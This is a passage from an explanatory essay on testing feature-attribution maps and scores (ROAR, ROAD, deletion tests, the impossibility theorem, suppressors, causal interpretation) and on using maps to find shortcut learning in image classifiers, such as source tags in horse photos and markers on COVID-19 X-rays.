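
Their alternative, ROAD ("remove and debias"), makes the removed pixels hard to detect. It replaces each one with a weighted average of its eight neighbours, counting the four direct neighbours twice as much as the diagonal ones, and adds a little noise. The filled image looks more like an ordinary one, so ROAD can use the original network without retraining it. Testing one method took 33 seconds instead of 65 minutes, and the rankings agreed well with those from retraining on images filled in the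 same way (rank correlations of 0.84 and 0.94).

ROAD's results are also more consistent. Removing the most important pixels first should rank the methods in much the same order as removing the least important first. The correlation between the two rankings was about zero when the holes were filled with a fixed colour, and about 0.6 with the new filling. Among four versions of Integrated Gradients, the SmoothGrad version came first and the squared and variance versions came last, which is nearly the reverse of Hooker's result. This ranking comes from small photographs that Hooker's group didn't use, so the filling may not explain the whole reversal. But Rong and colleagues report that their results on food photographs that both groups used support their findings. Because the rankings disagree, neither is a good basis for choosing a method on its own.

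*On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) reports that both ROAR and ROAD have a persistent bias related to blurriness. In an example from *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021), smoothing a method's maps was enough to raise its ROAR result to the level of Grad-CAM's. This is probably because removing pixels according to a smooth map takes out whole blocks, while a grainy map leaves neighbouring pixels from which a network can work out the missing ones. Blurring all the maps equally before comparing them would at least show how much of a method's lead comes from smoothness.

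### Data with a known answer

All these tests are indirect because no one knows the correct map. Researchers can avoid this problem by building a task in which only one part of the input determines the class. Yona and Greenfeld added a rectangle, a circle or nothing to images of digits, then trained one network to name the digit and another to name the shape. Each network classified 99% of test images correctly, which it could do only by using the relevant object. In their examples, both plain gradients and Guided Backpropagation highlighted the digit for the digit network and the added shape for the shape network.

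They also made pairs of photographs, such as an espresso beside a baboon, in which only the espresso determined the class. The trained network's maps highlighted the espresso, while those of two networks without this training highlighted both pictures. But the trained network was right only about 77% of the time, so it is less certain here which map would be correct. When a network misclassifies a pair, it may have used the baboon, and a map highlighting the baboon would then be correct.

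Even with synthetic data, a test must make clear which question its known answer addresses. Hooker's group generated data with 16 features that all contained a share of the same random noise, four of which also contained the signal that determined the class. They then tested the worst possible ranking, which put the 12 features without signal on top. Accuracy fell quickly as they removed these features without retraining the model, but with retraining it held steady until all 12 were gone. The group took this as proof that deletion without retraining can mistake a useless ranking for a good one.

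But the 12 features are suppressors. The model was a weighted sum, and the best weighted sum uses them to cancel the noise in the other four. Removing them damaged the trained model because it relied on them. A model retrained without them could instead cancel the noise using only the remaining four. Deletion therefore correctly showed what the trained model relied on, which a developer needs to know when looking for a fault in it. ROAR correctly showed which features carry the signal, which a scientist needs to know when looking for signs of a disease.

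Artificial tasks are usually easier than real ones, and a method that can separate a digit from a rectangle may still fail on a disease that affects a whole lung. Developers can test closer to their real problem by adding known evidence to real data, such as a small mark on every X-ray of one class, and checking that the network has learned to use it.

### How the choice of test changes the ranking

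A method can do well on one test and badly on another, as Guided Backpropagation did. It failed Adebayo's randomisation tests but passed Yona and Greenfeld's. In ROAR, it did worse than random order. But when Binder's group replaced regions with blurred copies, Guided Backpropagation was better than plain gradients, gradient times input and Integrated Gradients at finding the regions that mattered to the class score.

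Even small changes within one test can affect the result. Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026), in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, tested maps for a transformer that sorts breast MRI scans into "no lesion", "benign" and "malignant". They ran deletion on 116 scans, removing image patches by setting them to black, to white or to the scan's lowest intensity, or by attention masking, which keeps the transformer from using a patch at all. The table gives the deletion areas for some of the methods, where lower is better.

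| Order of the patches | Black | Lowest intensity | White | Attention masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.476 | 0.409 | 0.512 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.323 | 0.332 | 0.336 |
| Gradient Attention Rollout | 0.346 | 0.327 | 0.342 | 0.336 |
| Grad-SAM | 0.352 | 0.377 | 0.373 | 0.412 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.388 | 0.383 | 0.417 |

(Gradient Attention Rollout and Grad-SAM both combine attention weights with gradients for the class.)

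Gradient Attention Rollout and Grad-CAM are the top two methods in every column of the table, and their 95% confidence intervals always overlap. Gradient Attention Rollout leads by 0.001 with black patches, Grad-CAM leads with white or lowest-intensity patches, and they tie with attention masking. Poolpol and colleagues emphasise that the order of the methods changes from column to column, but the changes at the top are less impressive than that suggests.

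The gap between the methods and random order changes much more. Grad-CAM beats random order by 0.176 with attention masking but by only 0.008 with black patches, where HiResCAM does slightly worse than random. The "black" and "white" values lay far outside the range of any real scan, and with black patches every order gave an average confidence close to one third, roughly what guessing among three classes would give. The network's confidence had probably collapsed before the order of removal could matter. A hospital that ran only the black-patch test might conclude that all the maps were worthless, even though it would find two of them clearly useful with attention masking.

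The comparison also depends on whether the maps are for a particular class. Plain attention maps are the same for every class, so testing them against Grad-CAM's map for one class gives Grad-CAM an advantage. To remove this advantage, the group averaged each method's maps over the three classes. Grad-CAM's deletion area then rose from 0.336 to 0.475, the worst of eight methods, while attention rollout scored 0.413. This supports the group's view that part of Grad-CAM's lead comes from information about the class. However, the averaged versions also dropped the signs of the gradients, and either change could have hurt Grad-CAM.

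The maps' appearance was a poor guide to their scores. For a scan with a malignant lesion, all the class-specific maps highlighted the lesion, yet the methods' scores differed substantially. For a scan without a lesion, the two highest-scoring methods produced different maps. HiResCAM, which was designed to avoid Grad-CAM's averaging of gradients over the whole image, did worse than Grad-CAM in every column. The study covers one network, which classified only 57% of the scans correctly, so the ranking may not carry over to other models. However, a map can still be faithful to a weak classifier, and the effect of the replacement values is likely to appear elsewhere.

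### Harmless changes that alter the map

A map should also stay the same when nothing relevant has changed. Hooker and colleagues describe a test by Kindermans and colleagues that checks whether factors with no effect on the model's decision, such as a constant shift in the input, can change the explanation. Suppose a model multiplies a pixel's value by 2, so a pixel of 0.3 adds 0.6 to the score. If new software adds 1 to every pixel value, a developer can compensate by subtracting 2 from the model's bias. The pixel is now 1.3, and 2 × 1.3 − 2 is still 0.6. The two versions give the same output for every image.

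The gradient is 2 in both versions. Gradient times input gives the pixel a score of 0.6 in the old version and 2.6 in the new one. Integrated Gradients gives the same two scores if the baseline stays at zero, because zero was black before the shift and is darker than black after it. If the developer moves the baseline to 1, the new value for black, Integrated Gradients gives 0.6 again. Part of the instability therefore comes from not updating the baseline after the shift, which a developer can fix.

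Tiny changes to the image can also alter a map while the classification stays the same. The map may still be right, since a network's gradients can differ between two photographs that look identical. But a doctor who sees only one of the maps can't know that the other would have highlighted something else. A stable map isn't necessarily faithful either, because an edge detector also gives very stable pictures. People can also make maps misleading on purpose, which Sarpong and Commey count among the well-documented weaknesses of attribution methods.

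### A minimum set of tests

No single test is enough, but a team can run the tests below without retraining its main model. It should run them on the model and the kind of data that readers will see, since a method's results on other networks may not carry over.

- Randomise all the weights and recompute the maps, keeping the signs. If a map hardly changes, don't use the method, unless there is a good reason why the correct map should look the same for an untrained model.
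- Run deletion and insertion on at least a hundred or so inputs, with confidence intervals. Compare the method with random order and, for images, with an edge detector.
- Repeat deletion with a second replacement rule, preferably one that keeps the inputs realistic, such as ROAD's filling or attention masking. If the method beats random order under only one rule, report both results.
- Train a copy of the model on data with planted evidence, confirm that the copy relies on it, and check that the maps find it.
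- Make small changes that leave the class score almost the same, such as faint noise or a shift of one pixel, and report how much the maps change.

ROAR is worth the extra computation mainly for researchers who want to know which features carry information about the class. A good average over a hundred scans doesn't guarantee that the map of the next patient's scan is right, so for a single important decision, a team can also run deletion on that input. This takes about 20 runs of the classifier if each step removes 5% of the pixels.

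## What may be concluded from an attribution score

Suppose a bank's attribution chart has passed every test of faithfulness, and it gives income a score of +0.2 for one loan applicant. The score alone does not show that a higher income would raise the class score, and a score of zero would not show that a feature plays no part in the model. Even a large score is not enough to show that income helps predict who repays, or that a higher income makes people repay, though readers often interpret it in these ways.

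### What positive and zero scores leave open

Even in a simple weighted sum, raising a feature with a positive score can lower the class score. Suppose a model subtracts 0.01 from the predicted probability of repaying for every $1,000 of debt. An applicant owes $5,000, and the average applicant owes $20,000. With the average as the baseline, debt gets a score of −0.01 × (5 − 20) = +0.15. The score is positive because the applicant owes less than average, but borrowing more would still lower the prediction. A reader who knows that the model is a weighted sum can recover the effect of debt by dividing the score by the distance from the baseline, which gives 0.15/(−15) = −0.01 per $1,000.

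For a curved model, dividing a feature's attribution score by its change from the baseline doesn't give the slope at the case. Suppose a model of one feature t is f(t) = t² − t, the case is at t = 0.75 and the baseline is at 0. A complete method must assign the feature the whole difference, f(0.75) − f(0) = −0.1875. But the slope at 0.75 is 2t − 1 = +0.5, so a small increase in the feature raises the class score. At t = 1, the attribution score is exactly 0 and the slope is +1, so a score of zero doesn't show that the model ignores the feature.

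A second model, g(t) = −t/4, has the same attribution score at 0.75, −0.1875, but its slope is −0.25. Someone who knows the case, the baseline and the attribution score still can't tell whether the model is f or g, so they can't tell whether to raise or lower the feature to increase the output.

### The impossibility theorem

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that this problem is very general. The paper treats the reader as testing a hypothesis about the model. The null hypothesis might be that a small increase in the feature raises the class score, and the alternative that it lowers the score. The reader may use any decision rule, including a randomized one, that relies only on the attribution scores.

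Specificity is the probability that the reader keeps the null hypothesis when it is true, and sensitivity is the probability that the reader rejects it when the alternative is true. The group calculates both for the worst case among all the models that fit each hypothesis. A reader who ignores the scores and rejects the null hypothesis 30% of the time has a sensitivity of 0.3 and a specificity of 0.7. The two add up to 1 for any other rate of guessing as well.

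The theorem states that for any attribution method that is complete and linear,

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity,

so no decision rule does better than guessing. "Linear" has a particular meaning here. If a model is a sum of separate functions, one per feature, then each feature must get the score it would get if its function were the whole model. Integrated Gradients and SHAP with the marginal rule are both complete and linear.

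The theorem needs two assumptions:

- Part of the baseline lies outside the range that the reader is asking about. If the question is about changing income by up to $5,000, at least one comparison record must have an income further away than that.
- The class of possible models is rich enough to include models that behave in either of the two ways near the case and follow straight lines elsewhere. Neural networks built from ReLUs satisfy this at moderate sizes, because they can reproduce any function made of straight pieces.

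The proof keeps the model fixed near the case and changes it further away. In the example, we can keep f unchanged between t = 0.65 and t = 0.85, and replace the curve below 0.65 with a straight line from f(0.65) = −0.2275 to any value at the baseline, t = 0. If the line ends at −2.1875, the attribution score at 0.75 becomes −0.1875 + 2.1875 = +2. If it ends at −0.1875, the score becomes 0.

The same construction works for g, so some rising model and some falling model have the same attribution score. A rule that uses only attribution scores must reject the null hypothesis with the same probability p for both, so its sensitivity can't exceed p and its specificity can't exceed 1 − p. Linearity extends the argument to models with many features, because one can build such a model by adding functions of single features.

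The theorem also applies to whether the model responds to a feature at all, since one can pair a flat function with a sloping one. Bilodeau and colleagues give as an example an analysis of cancer drug trials, which concluded that eligibility criteria with Shapley values near zero had no effect on the trial's measure of survival. Strictly, the theorem doesn't cover this case, because it requires features with more than a few possible values, and a trial either applies a criterion or drops it. The conclusion is still unsafe, because a Shapley value is an average and can be zero when positive and negative contributions cancel, as in the two-feature model from Létoffé's group.

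A nonzero score is more informative than a zero score. Integrated Gradients and SHAP with the marginal rule give zero to any feature that the model ignores everywhere. So if the calculation is accurate, a nonzero score shows that the model responds to the feature somewhere, though perhaps not near the case being explained.

### What the theorem covers

The theorem applies only to attribution methods that are complete and linear. Sarpong and Commey misstate it in the introduction to their survey, where they write that no attribution method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements at once. SHAP is both complete and linear, and the theorem limits what a reader can infer from its scores. Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025), in *Feature Attribution from First Principles*, describe the theorem more accurately as showing that, under very general assumptions, a large positive score doesn't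 justify concluding that the feature is important to the prediction. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME aren't complete, so the theorem doesn't apply to them. Bilodeau's group expected a similar result for SHAP with the conditional rule but didn't prove one.

The theorem describes the worst case. It shows that no rule works for every model in a rich class, which doesn't mean that the scores mislead people about the particular model a bank uses. The group argues that ordinary statistical tests also have to hold in the worst case. It also worked out an average case for the models axⁿ − x, with the coefficient a drawn from a standard normal distribution. At x = 1, for certain baselines with an average of zero, the attribution score and the slope have opposite signs for between 25% and 50% of the models.

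For n = 2, the sign of the attribution score matches the direction of the slope about 69% to 71% of the time. This is little or no better than always answering "the output falls" without looking at the scores, which would be right 69% of the time.

Another reply is that the theorem does not apply to simple models. Taimeskhanov and Garreau make this precise for methods that are complete and linear and that give zero to ignored features. For a smooth model, such a method's scores equal the slope times the distance from the baseline, plus a remainder. Under a further continuity condition, the model's curvature limits the size of the remainder. For f at 0.75, the slope times the distance is 0.5 × 0.75 = 0.375 and the remainder is −0.5625, so the score is −0.1875. For a weighted sum the remainder is zero, which is why dividing by the distance worked for debt. These scores are therefore a good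 guide to the slope only if the model is nearly straight from the baseline to the case.

Bilodeau's group shows that the plain gradient can be used to tell whether a model responds to a small enough change, while complete and linear methods fail even there because they still depend on what the model does at the baseline. But in the proof, how small the change must be depends on the model. A reader interested in a particular change, such as $5,000 more income, also needs to know that the slope doesn't change abruptly within that range.

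In *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) start with all the models that a reader considers possible and that give the prediction in question. They call an explanation informative if the models that also fit it form a less complex set, where complexity means the ability to fit random labels. If the reader knows only that the model is differentiable, its gradient is not informative, because the gradient could change sharply just beyond the case being explained. SHAP values are not informative if the model could be a decision tree of any depth. With ten features, the ten SHAP values summarise 1,023 unknown averages.

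Gradients and SHAP values become informative for simpler models, gradients when the model's slopes are limited and can't change too fast, and SHAP values when the model uses trees of limited depth. A developer can also make a gradient informative by guaranteeing that it stays nearly the same for all inputs close to the case. Günther and colleagues doubt that current local explanations would be appropriate under Article 86 of the EU AI Act without such additions.

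Their definition is demanding because it depends on what the explanation reveals about the model as a whole. A gradient that is uninformative in this sense still gives the correct slope at the applicant's own record. But an applicant can't act on an infinitely small change, so they need some guarantee about nearby records.

### Experiments on trained networks

Training might still produce well-behaved models despite the theorem, so Bilodeau's group tested five attribution methods on eight standard datasets. Five of the datasets were tables, about wines, credit applications, chess positions, bacterial proteins and the age of shellfish. The other three were collections of small images. For each dataset, the group trained ten neural networks and explained 20 test cases.

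To find the right answers, they moved one feature at a time up and down by as much as 10% of its range and recorded the model's output. They then asked two questions of the attribution scores:

- Would raising the feature increase the output more than lowering it? The test answered yes if the attribution score was above a threshold.
- Is the model unusually sensitive to the feature, with an output that varies more than in 80% of comparable cases? The test answered yes if the size of the score, ignoring its sign, was above a threshold.

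SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to guessing in almost every experiment. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better than guessing on some of the tables, but they often failed too. On the images, all five methods were close to guessing. The group tried 40 thresholds, so a bad choice of cutoff can't explain these results.

Part of this failure probably comes from how the test used the scores. For the question about raising a feature, a high score was taken to mean that the feature should go up, whether the feature was above or below the baseline. In the debt example, that would give the wrong answer even though the model is a weighted sum. The group tried Integrated Gradients with two baselines, and the minimum value of each feature generally worked better than the average, perhaps because a feature is never below its minimum, so the sign of its distance from the baseline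 can't mislead.

The experiment therefore fairly tests a common way to read the scores, but it may underestimate how much information they contain. The image results are also hard to apply to ordinary maps because they concern single pixels, and most people who look at a map want to know about a region.

### Querying the model directly

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the task first and then running the model on changed inputs to answer it. For the loan applicant, this could work as follows:

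1. State the question with amounts, such as "Would up to $10,000 more income raise the predicted probability of repaying by at least 2 percentage points?"
2. Make copies of the application with income raised by $1,000, $2,000 and so on up to $10,000, leaving everything else alone.
3. Run the model on each copy and compare the outputs with the original.
4. Report the answer together with the range and the features that stayed fixed.

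Two extra runs are enough to distinguish the two models with the same attribution score. From t = 0.65 to t = 0.85, f rises from −0.2275 to −0.1275, while g falls from −0.1625 to −0.2125.

The number of runs needed depends on how fast the output can change. If it can't change by more than 1 percentage point per $1,000, an increase of 2 points anywhere in the range must produce an increase of at least 1.5 points in one of the ten copies. Without such a limit, the output could jump undetected between two of the tested incomes. The limit may be hard to establish for a large network, but the applicant can always get a reliable answer about one specific income.

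Testing many features together takes many more model runs. Bilodeau's group considers a watermark that covers ten pixels of an X-ray and asks whether changing those pixels by 5% can change the output by more than 1%. About 20,000 runs on randomly changed copies would detect a sensitive model over 90% of the time and never raise a false alarm, again assuming a limit on how fast the output can change. SHAP can also take many runs. For tabular data, the group averaged over 100 comparison records and 500 subsets of features, which can take up to 50,000 runs for a single case.

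A developer who can query a model directly but has no idea what is wrong with it can still use attribution scores to choose which features to query.

### When an important feature says nothing about the class

Attribution scores describe the model, but many readers want to learn about the disease or the borrowers. A suppressor feature shows how a map can describe the model correctly and still mislead those readers. Suppose feature 1 is the brightness of a suspicious spot on a scan, and feature 2 is the brightness of a patch of background. The spot's brightness is a signal, +1 in sick patients and −1 in healthy ones, plus noise from the scanner's exposure. The background's brightness is that same noise alone. The model subtracts feature 2 from feature 1, which leaves only the signal, so it classifies every patient correctly.

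A sick patient with noise of 2 has the input (3, 2) and a class score of 1. With a baseline of zeros, Integrated Gradients and Shapley values both give +3 to the spot and −2 to the background. A bright background is equally common in sick and healthy patients, but a radiologist could easily conclude from the −2 that it is evidence against the disease. For another sick patient, with noise of −2, the input is (−1, −2) and the attribution scores are −1 for the spot and +2 for the background. The background then seems to support the diagnosis, and the spot, which contains the only signal, seems to count against it.

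*Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* analyzes a more general version of this example and finds that gradients, LIME, SHAP and Integrated Gradients all give the suppressor a nonzero score. Keeping only the highest-ranked features doesn't reliably exclude the suppressor, because its weight can be more than twice that of the informative feature.

The conditional rule for replacing missing features doesn't solve it either. If the noise is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 2, the Shapley values for the first patient become about +0.82 and +0.18. The background gets a positive score because knowing the noise makes it easier to interpret the bright spot.

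Haufe and colleagues argue that an attribution method should give a feature a nonzero score only if the feature is statistically associated with the true class. They consider this necessary for most uses of attribution, such as checking a model against medical knowledge, discovering new signs of a disease or choosing a treatment. By this standard, the background should score zero. Methods that use the statistics of the data can achieve this. One such method, Pattern, scores each feature by its covariance with the model's output. In this example, the covariance is 1 for the spot and 0 for the background.

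The model does use the background. Without feature 2, the best possible classifier would rely on the spot alone, and its accuracy would fall from 100% to about 69%. A developer who deleted feature 2 because it had no association with the disease would make the model much less accurate. In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) found that one kind of Shapley value worked better for credit risk and another for biological discovery.

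Haufe's requirement is also a problem when features are informative only in combination. In Raskutti's coin-flip example, both coins would have to score zero, although together they determine the class. The mathematical analysis covers two features and a linear model, so it is unclear how much suppressors distort typical maps. Suppressors may not be the main reason uninformative features get high scores. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, found that attribution to a watermark depended mostly on whether it was visible in the image and hardly at all on whether it was informative.

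Suppressors complicate an auditor's work too. Suppose an employer's aptitude test gives men five extra points for reasons unrelated to how well they would do the job. A good model would subtract the five points, so sex would get a nonzero score even though the model uses it to remove a bias. Deleting the sex column would bring the bias back, though the law might not allow the correction. The auditor can't tell from the score whether the model is discriminating or correcting for a bias. To find out, they need data on how sex is related to the test results and to job performance.

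### Effects on the model and effects in the world

Sarpong and Commey list three kinds of causal claim made in published applications of attribution methods: that a feature caused the prediction, that raising the feature by one unit would change the prediction by the attribution score, and that the feature matters more than another for the underlying phenomenon. They argue that no standard attribution method supports any of these claims without strong extra assumptions.

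Even for most weighted sums, it is wrong to read a feature's attribution score as the effect of adding one unit to that feature. If each $1,000 of income adds 0.02 to the class score, an applicant who earns $10,000 more than the average gets an attribution score of 0.2 for income, but another $1,000 would add only 0.02. Anyone with access to the model can test a claim about what causes a prediction by changing an input and running the model again. However, this experiment can't establish whether the feature causes the outcome in the world.

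Consider a model that estimates a patient's risk of lung disease from the features below. All four could get high attribution scores.

| Feature | Relation to the disease | Change | Predicted risk | Actual risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smoking | Cause | The patient stops smoking | Falls | Falls over time |
| Cough | Effect | The patient takes cough medicine | Falls | Stays the same |
| Stained fingers | Shares a cause, smoking | The patient washes off the stains | Falls | Stays the same |
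| Background brightness of the scan | None; a suppressor | Someone edits this one value | Changes | Stays the same |

The suppressor also shows that "changing a feature" can mean two things. Editing only the background value in the input (3, 2) from 2 to 3 lowers the class score from 1 to 0. But if the scanner's exposure goes up by 1, both features rise, the input becomes (4, 3), and the class score stays at 1. Attribution scores computed with the marginal rule describe edits to the input, which ignore such connections between features.

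These connections can also hide a feature's influence. Suppose the data includes salt intake and blood pressure, but the model reads only blood pressure. With the marginal rule, salt gets a score of zero, although eating less salt could lower the patient's blood pressure and therefore the model's output. *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) explains that marginal Shapley values can show only direct effects, so they can miss root causes that work through other features. Its alternative includes the causal relationships between features, which someone has to supply. The resulting scores still describe changes in the model's output rather than in the patient's health.

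### Advising an applicant what to change

Advising a rejected applicant requires knowing both how the model responds to its inputs and how an action would change those inputs. Suppose a bank's model adds 0.02 to its score for each $1,000 of income and 0.03 for each year in the current job. An applicant with eight years in a job could earn $5,000 more by moving to another company. If the bank relied on an attribution chart, or on a query that changes only income, it would expect the move to raise the score by 0.10. But moving also resets the years in the job to zero, which lowers the score by 0.24, so the score would fall by 0.14 overall. The bank should therefore work out every input the action would change and run the model on the complete new record.

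Counterfactual explanations can have the same problem. In the scan example, the smallest change that brings the input (3, 2) to the boundary between sick and healthy moves it to (2.5, 2.5), and half of that change consists of brightening the background. Haufe's group cites a proof by Karimi and colleagues that recommending actions generally requires complete knowledge of the causal relationships, which ordinary observational data can't provide. Karimi's group also developed methods that need only partial knowledge, and for a loan application, common sense may be enough to identify the most important causal relationships.

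A bank could truthfully tell a rejected applicant, "If your income were $5,000 higher and nothing else in your application changed, our current model would have approved the loan." The bank can check this claim about the model with a single run. Advising the applicant to seek a higher income goes further, because the bank then has to consider what else would change and whether it will still be using the same model when the applicant returns. It should also consider whether the higher income would make the applicant more likely to repay. If the higher income would only improve the score, the applicant could end up with a loan they can't afford.

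## Using maps to find shortcuts and scientific leads

Attribution maps are most useful to developers looking for a fault and scientists looking for a hypothesis, because both can check what a map suggests. A developer who suspects that a classifier relies on the wrong part of a picture can change that part and run the classifier again, and a scientist can do an experiment. A false lead wastes some of their time, whereas an applicant who acts on one may change jobs needlessly. But the maps still have to identify real faults often enough to be worth checking, and the evidence on whether they do is mixed.

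### The tag on the horse pictures

A shortcut is a feature that predicts the class in the training data but not where people will use the model. Researchers often call a classifier that relies on a shortcut a "Clever Hans", after a horse that seemed to understand human language. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) recounts that Hans was reading his questioners' faces and couldn't answer when he didn't see a face.

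The best-known success of attribution maps comes from *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019), which studied two classifiers trained on PASCAL VOC 2007, a standard collection of 9,963 photographs. One was a deep neural network, and the other used Fisher vectors, an older technique that summarises the statistics of small patches of an image. Both recognised horses very well in the usual tests.

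The group then made maps with layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). For some horse pictures, the network's map highlighted the horse and rider, while the Fisher vector classifier's map mostly highlighted the lower left corner, where a tag named the photograph's source. About a fifth of the horse pictures had such a tag, and it was distinctive of horse pictures. The test pictures came from the same collection, so the classifier's test results did not reveal the problem.

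Lapuschkin and colleagues then tested the tag's effect by editing images. When they cut the tag out of horse pictures, the Fisher vector classifier's score for "horse" fell significantly, while the network's score hardly changed. When they pasted a tag onto a photograph of a Ferrari, the Fisher vector classifier's prediction changed from "car" to "horse". These edits are much stronger evidence than the map because they show directly how the tag affects the output.

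People can find a shortcut this way only if they look at pictures that contain it. If a fifth of the horse pictures have a tag, someone who looks at maps for ten random horse pictures has about an 11% chance of seeing no tag. If only one in a hundred had a tag, that chance would be about 90%.

Looking at maps by hand is slow, so the group also introduced Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy), which clusters similar maps from across a whole dataset. A person then looks at a few maps from each cluster. For the horse pictures, SpRAy found four clusters: horses with riders, tags in upright pictures, tags in wide pictures, and hurdles and other riding equipment.

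SpRAy also found a fault in the deep network that the group had missed when looking through maps for all 20 classes. The network needed square images, so the software padded photographs at the borders. For aeroplanes, the padding was mostly plain blue like the sky, and the network had learned to use it as a sign of an aeroplane. Changing the padding strongly affected the output. This example shows better than the horses how a map can reveal something nobody was looking for, although a person still had to notice that one cluster looked odd.

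SpRAy doesn't always work this well. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, used it to label which images contained a shortcut, in datasets where very few images broke the link between the shortcut and the class. It did poorly with this imbalance and with complex features. A tag in a corner is an easy case because it looks much the same every time.

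### X-ray models that recognised the hospital

In 2020, many research groups reported neural networks that could detect COVID-19 from chest X-rays. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, trained networks in the same way to find out what they had learned. Their first dataset included 408 X-rays of COVID-19 patients from a public collection compiled from journal figures and websites. The 112,120 X-rays without COVID-19 all came from one American hospital. Any consistent difference between the two sources, such as how staff marked or cropped the images, therefore predicted the diagnosis perfectly.

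The networks did very well on new X-rays from the same sources, but lost half their performance on X-rays from Spanish hospitals. The group considered other explanations for the drop. Simpler models did no better on the Spanish X-rays, so the networks' complexity didn't explain the drop. It also remained when the group counted Spanish X-rays as positive only if a radiologist had seen signs of COVID-19.

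The maps helped identify the shortcuts. DeGrave and colleagues used Expected Gradients, which averages Integrated Gradients over many baselines, and chose X-rays without COVID-19 as the baselines. The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, as they should, but they also often highlighted the "L" or "R" markers that label the patient's left or right side, as well as arrows, the edges of the picture and the diaphragm.

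The group then checked these leads in two other ways. First, they trained a second kind of network to redraw X-rays without COVID-19 to look like X-rays with it, and vice versa. The network changed the density of the lungs, a real sign of the disease, but it also often added or removed markers and changed the edges of the picture. This shows that the shortcuts were in the data, since a method that doesn't use attribution scores also picked them up.

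The researchers tested this more directly by swapping the markers between an X-ray with COVID-19 and one without. In the pair the paper shows, the log-odds of COVID-19 fell by 5.63 for the first image and rose by 13.85 for the second. This means the odds fell by a factor of about 280 in the first and rose by a factor of about a million in the second. As a control, they swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size. None lowered the first score as much as the marker did, and only four raised the second score more. In another image, moving the patient's shoulders to the top corners raised the log-odds by 6.57, which was also more than nearly all the random patches did.

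Without that control, a developer couldn't tell whether the network responded to the marker or just to the damage. The examples don't show how large the effect is for a typical patient, but together with the drop at the new hospitals, they are convincing evidence.

According to the University of Washington's Allen School (2021), even before using the maps, the researchers suspected that networks trained on so little data for a new disease would learn to recognise the dataset instead of the disease. The maps then helped them find out what was wrong.

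Testing in a new hospital isn't enough either, because some shortcuts also work there. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could recognise a patient's sex, and the direction the X-ray was taken from, in both datasets. If either is also correlated with COVID-19 in the new hospital, a model can use it and still pass the test.

A shortcut may also have no location for a map to highlight. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* tested four collections of COVID-19 X-rays, using a separate "detective" model for each shortcut. If the detective can separate patients with and without COVID-19 better than chance, the shortcut exists in the data. COVIDx, a public collection, had shortcuts in image sharpness and contrast, while the other three, curated by medical professionals, had neither. Sharpness affects the whole image, so a heat map of a model that used it might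 well highlight the lungs and look reassuring.

### Faults that nobody suspects

We hear about the maps in the horse and COVID-19 examples because they led to findings. To learn how often maps reveal a fault, researchers have to plant faults in classifiers and see whether people using the maps notice them.

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020), in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, placed pictures of birds against sky and dogs against bamboo forest, then trained a network to tell birds from dogs. When shown only the backgrounds, the network gave the matching answer 97% of the time, so it had learned to use the background as a shortcut. Maps from the attribution methods they tested marked the background as important.

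The methods were much worse at revealing mistakes in the labels. The group swapped the labels of 10% of the training images and compared the maps of those images with maps from a network trained on the correct labels. The maps looked very similar, with a structural similarity of 0.73 to 0.99, where 1 means identical. This isn't surprising, because a mislabeled picture of a dog still shows the same dog.

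In one user study, 54 participants acted as quality testers for a company selling a dog breed classifier. They saw photographs, the classifier's predictions and maps made with plain gradients, SmoothGrad or Integrated Gradients. They then rated whether they would recommend selling the model, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). With plain gradients and SmoothGrad, the median rating was 4 for a sound model and 2 for a model that relied on the background. With Integrated Gradients, it was 3 for both models.

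The maps did make some people suspicious. Most participants who saw the shortcut model's maps said they didn't highlight what they had expected, but some still recommended the model. Participants rejected models that gave wrong answers much more firmly, mostly because of the predictions rather than the maps. A shortcut is harder to catch because the predictions look right, and that is when a developer most needs the map.

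The participants in that study could see the suspicious background in the pictures. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, asked what happens when a developer doesn't know what to look for. They used hand X-rays (to estimate bone age), knee X-rays and dog photographs. In each dataset, they gave one class a shortcut, either a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background.

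Before testing any maps, they also checked whether each model relied on the shortcut. They added the shortcut to images that the model had put in other classes, and counted how often the model switched to the shortcut's class. A "shortcut model" had to switch more than 85% of the time, and a sound model less than 10%.

When the test image contained a tag, the maps of the shortcut models highlighted it, but the maps of sound models often did too. The group compared each map with an ideal one that highlighted only the tag. For plain gradients on the hand X-rays, the similarity was 0.65 for the shortcut model and 0.56 for the sound one. On the dog photographs, it was 0.71 for the shortcut model and 0.76 for the sound one, so the map matched the tag slightly better for the model that didn't rely on it. All the methods had trouble with the blurred background.

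The group also compared the shortcut model's maps with the sound model's on images that didn't contain the shortcut. The maps were quite similar for Guided Backpropagation on hand X-rays (0.75). They were less similar for the other methods (0.35 to 0.39), but a developer still might not have noticed anything wrong, because noisy maps differ anyway and someone checking a single model has no sound copy to compare it with. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues more optimistically that some explanations may be effective for finding unknown shortcuts. But its evaluation also compares explanations from models with and without the shortcut, so it has the same practical problem.

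The 2022 study included a larger experiment with 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model before. Only some were told that the model might rely on a shortcut. Besides SmoothGrad, the experiment tested TCAV, which measures how strongly a model responds to a concept that the user defines with example images, and a method that lists the training images that most influenced a prediction. The table gives the median ratings, from 1 to 5 as before.

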